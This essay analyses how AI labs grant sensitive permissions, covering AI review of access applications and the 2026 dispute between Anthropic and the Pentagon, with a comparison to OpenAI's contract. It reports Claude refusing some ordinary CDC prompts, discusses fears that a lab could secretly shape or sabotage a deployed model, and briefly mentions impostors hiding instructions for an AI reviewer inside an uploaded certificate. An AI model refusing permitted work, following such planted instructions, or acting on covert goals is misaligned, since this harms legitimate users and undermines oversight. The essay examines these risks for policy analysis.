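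One of the British teams that advise on export licenses is testing an automated tool that sorts cases, but the UK Government has not yet reported results.

AI reviewers would bring their own risks. One model's blind spot would affect every application. An impostor could hide instructions to the AI in an uploaded certificate, or use another AI to test hundreds of versions of an application before submitting the best one. Honest applicants can use AI to write applications too. If applying becomes almost effortless, applications might rise from 100 a day to 200, and the lab would need to cut its review time per application by more than half to keep up.

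A lab could limit these risks by restricting which decisions it leaves to AI. For Defense Access, it might let the AI approve applications that meet every published requirement and send the rest to people. Nobody would lose access because of an AI's mistake, although a few impostors might get in. For Red Team Access, where a wrongful approval does more damage, the AI could prepare the file and a person could decide. Before either change, the lab should test the AI on past applications with some convincing fakes mixed in, and count the wrongful approvals and refusals made by the AI and by staff. Anthropic doesn't say on its program page whether AI already takes part in these reviews.

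Cheap review could also change what the labs review. They now rely on the testing firm to get each client's consent, because nobody has time to check every job. If an AI could check a job for a few cents, a lab could ask for the client's signed authorization each time, confirm it with the client directly, and unlock exploit development only for that client's systems. The small testing firm with 50 clients would then need 50 quick decisions, each based on the most important fact, whether the client consented. Most of the delay would come from waiting for clients to reply.

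## Permissions negotiated with governments

A security testing firm that wants Claude to write exploits has to give Anthropic documentation and usually accept monitoring, and Anthropic loses little if it refuses the firm. A defense ministry, by contrast, can keep its plans secret, run the model on a network the lab can't monitor, and retaliate if the lab refuses.

### Anthropic's clause for government customers

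Anthropic's usage policy lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal authority. Anthropic must first judge that the contract's limits and safeguards are adequate. An agency without such a contract must follow the public text, which bans using Claude for targeting or battlefield management.

In 2024, Anthropic described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns. The bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary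 Judgment* (2026).

Those terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But for Claude Gov, the set of models Anthropic makes for national security users, both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't stop anything.

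### The dispute with the Pentagon

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two restrictions, one on autonomous warfare and one on surveillance.

Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. More reliable models could resolve the first objection, but resolving the second would probably require a change in the law.

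On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the company's restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

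Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the designation.

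### Two courts and two statutes

The first law that Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Just Security describes the designation as a narrow power to protect the most sensitive military systems by overriding ordinary contracting. The Pentagon also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts disagreed.

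On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had designated it a supply chain risk when it didn't meet the legal definition. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining concern was a lack of trust in Anthropic, which it tied partly to the company's statements in the press.

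In early September, Michael posted that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk still stood, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was reviewing the action under the 2018 law, and in April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. On September 25 a panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop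 it from doing authorized work.

The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the Washington majority held that a reasonable fear of sabotage was enough. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and excluding Anthropic's products from defense work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and granting a rehearing wouldn't decide who wins.

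### The two objections

Officials objected to case-by-case permission, saying it was unworkable for the military to negotiate individual uses with a company. They also objected to fixed limits, at least those built into the model, because it was unworkable to have the model block some uses unexpectedly.

The first goes back to a meeting on December 4, 2025. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. In his memo, Michael called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". If Michael's account is accurate, the worry is reasonable. An officer in the middle of an operation may have no secure line to Anthropic, and the person who answers may lack the security clearance to discuss the request.

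Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy. Michael also cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. But the episode shows why a lab that can't see how its model is used might ask questions, and why a military customer might take a question as interference.

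Offering exceptions was also a concession, because the two limits would otherwise have applied however good the reason for crossing them. The phone call was necessary only because Anthropic was apparently willing to make exceptions.

For the second objection, the government pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. The refusals were the same type of mistake as Fable 5's biology block.

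The CDC's experience is less relevant to Claude Gov. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the model doesn't change by itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it goes into use. Refusals could still be a surprise, because training shapes Claude Gov's behavior too and no test covers every request. Anthropic could reduce the surprises by providing a list of known refusals with each model.

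The government later said it had a deeper fear, that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. The California judge noted that this risk didn't depend on what the contract allowed, so signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed it. The same risk exists with any supplier whose model the Pentagon can't fully inspect.

According to Courthouse News, Katsas asked at the oral argument in May why Anthropic couldn't build the limit on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer said that wasn't currently possible. A built-in limit would no longer depend on the Pentagon keeping its word, but it would also be the kind of block that officials objected to.

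If a customer rejects both case-by-case exceptions and fixed limits, the supplier has almost no way to restrict a lawful use. It can only agree with the customer on difficult cases before they arise, or decline to sell.

### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. It defends the Pentagon's position on democratic grounds, arguing that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. In a statement, its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

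This argument is strongest when the supplier disagrees with a policy. If one company can forbid a lawful operation because it dislikes the war, so can the makers of the military's maps and radios. The argument is weaker when the supplier knows something about the product that the customer doesn't. A manufacturer that rates a rope for 200 kilograms isn't setting policy for the army, and Anthropic makes a similar claim when it says Claude can't reliably run lethal autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon could test that claim itself.

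The surveillance limit is harder to defend as a safety rating, because Anthropic was partly arguing that the law is inadequate. Under an "all lawful uses" standard, the Pentagon's own lawyers, rather than elected officials, initially decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress may never have considered the use. A supplier's limit can fill that gap for a while, but without a vote.

Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. As Lawfare puts it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". If the Pentagon had simply let the contract end, Anthropic would have kept its limits without restricting the military. The argument about democracy supports ending the contract much better than it supports Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

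### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use on the day of Hegseth's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also includes what OpenAI calls the relevant contract language, which starts by allowing "all lawful purposes".

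The contract language is narrower than the red lines. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but under the contract, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't forbid the system from directing it independently.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so later changes to them won't loosen the contract's limits. The printed passage only partly supports this. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. Another part of the contract may specify which version applies.

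On March 2, OpenAI announced additional language saying that the system may not be used intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the Pentagon buys from companies. This addresses a serious weakness of relying on existing law, which may let an agency buy information that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance of foreigners that also picks up Americans. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

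OpenAI relies on technical safeguards for much of the rest. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates its own classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company argues that a cloud service can't power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. That seems right for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less certain for a weapon with a reliable data link.

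This arrangement gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic couldn't change a deployed model, while OpenAI can update a classifier during a war, and the update could block something that worked the day before. The Pentagon's objection to unexpected blocks therefore can't have been absolute. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's contract ties its limits largely to rules the Pentagon already has to follow, so the Pentagon sees a block as help with compliance rather than a company's veto.

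OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Amodei disagreed, reportedly calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published in March. The two companies are competitors judging each other's contracts, and outsiders can read only the passages that OpenAI chose to publish.

### What needs OpenAI's approval

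OpenAI later published general principles for this work. The company says it brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give independent advice. It added the principles and their approval requirements to its usage policy on November 20, 2026.

OpenAI's policy prohibits using its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The rule depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as agencies, and even harmless tasks. An analyst who wants ChatGPT to summarize a newspaper article for an intelligence report would seem to need approval. Anthropic's ordinary policy would probably allow this. OpenAI doesn't define the three purposes, so a police officer can't tell whether drafting a press release counts.

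Approval has to come from OpenAI, but neither document specifies which person, committee or rank must give it. In its principles, OpenAI promises only a "set process" whose "recommendations" will establish precedent, which suggests that one group advises and someone else decides. The policy also sets no deadline for an answer.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | A government contract that departs from the usage policy | Any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose, and exceptions to other bans |
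| Who approves | The company; no person or body named | The company; no person or body named |
| What the company considers | Whether the contract's limits and safeguards adequately reduce harm | The partner, the use, the safeguards, the partner's commitments and the principles |
| Limits that approval can't remove | None in the clause | Mass domestic surveillance; high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment; evading the law or oversight |

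The last row shows an advantage for OpenAI. Anthropic was willing to lose the Pentagon's business over its two limits, yet its public clause doesn't mention them. As written, the clause would let Anthropic waive either limit for a government customer if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

The approval rule's main addition seems to be law enforcement, since OpenAI's October 2025 policy already required approval for national security and intelligence work. OpenAI says existing agreements keep any permissions they expressly grant, so the February contract doesn't have to go through the new process.

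The principles are more flexible on weapons than the February red line was. OpenAI won't support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but this doesn't require a human decision on every action. People can decide beforehand what type of target the system may engage, for how long and in what area. Targeting uses get closer scrutiny but aren't banned outright. OpenAI has in effect replaced a rule with a standard. It attributes this to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment.

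### A drone attack on a base

Suppose a swarm of armed drones is approaching a military base, and the commander wants an AI system to assign interceptors faster than people can approve each shot. (A language model might be a poor tool for this, which was part of Anthropic's point.)

Under Anthropic's limit, the commander would have to know whether intercepting the drones counts as lethal autonomous warfare. It may not, because the drones have no crew, but the interceptors could kill someone on the ground. The commander could call Anthropic to ask, but the drones might arrive before the question was settled.

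The commander gets a quicker answer under OpenAI's contract, because the Pentagon can look up whether its own policy requires human control. Even if the use is allowed, however, a classifier could block it or the cloud connection could fail. Under OpenAI's later principles, the company could approve the system in advance for unmanned targets within a few kilometers of the base, so nobody would need to call for approval during an attack.

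A contract with fixed limits could also include an emergency clause that lets a named commander exceed a limit to prevent an imminent loss of life. The commander would then have to report the use to the Pentagon's inspector general within, say, 72 hours. If commanders invoked the clause every week, the inspector general would know that either the limit was wrong or commanders were abusing the exception. Commanders would no longer need to call for permission in an emergency, but the clause would suit base defense much better than surveillance, which seldom has to start within minutes.

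### Unequal customers and secret uses

Government customers get permissions that nobody else can apply for. A small testing firm may use Claude to attack a system only if its owner consents. The January 2026 terms let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations, presumably without the targets' consent. Legal authority can justify this difference, because a military has powers that a private firm lacks. It doesn't justify giving a large agency better terms than a small one with the same authority and oversight.

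OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, but it says alliance status alone isn't enough. It also considers a partner's democratic governance, respect for rights and legal oversight. Those are relevant differences between governments, but "strategic alignment may matter" too, so two countries with similar records could get different answers. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. That would formally treat the labs equally, although a lab without cleared staff and a classified cloud service couldn't easily accept those terms.

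The public can check very little of this. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's terms came out because the company sued. If Anthropic had signed, the emails and Michael's memo would probably have stayed private. OpenAI promises to build a body of "case law" from its decisions, but says it will share this with "the company", meaning its own staff.

Monitoring by the supplier only partly solves the problem. Anthropic would learn that a limit had been broken only if somebody told it. OpenAI's cleared staff might see a violation, but secrecy rules could prevent them from revealing it. The remedy OpenAI mentions is to end the contract, which would mean giving up a major customer over evidence it might not be able to disclose.

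OpenAI says it is "not elected and is not a government oversight body". Its principles call for officials with enough authority and access to oversee high-risk uses, supported where necessary by audit logs or software that detects misuse. Those officials could provide oversight that neither the lab nor the public can, provided they don't report to the people whose work they check. The labs could help by giving congressional committees a classified list of approved and refused uses and publishing the totals.

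### Pressure from the largest customer

Most customers can threaten a lab only with the loss of their own business, but a government can also push other customers away. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. At $1 billion, the loss would be five times the most Anthropic could have earned from the agreement, with the difference coming from other customers.

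Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's request for a rehearing argues that the September ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The panel majority would presumably answer that the law addresses security risks and doesn't punish anyone. But a lab deciding whether to refuse a request will mostly consider what happened to the last lab that refused. The government can also act as a regulator, as it did in June when it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

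A lab with an unusually capable model has some bargaining power with the government. In April, within weeks of the designation, senior White House officials were talking with Amodei about cooperating on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. If a competitor of Anthropic's is the next to refuse a demand, it may not have a model that the government wants as much.

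A lab that approves uses one at a time can yield to government pressure a little in each decision without anyone outside noticing. If it has published a fixed limit, it has to change the text or break its commitment. Outsiders can see that OpenAI moved from a flat prohibition on autonomous weapons to a more flexible standard only because it published both versions. They can therefore ask for its reasons, which may be sound.
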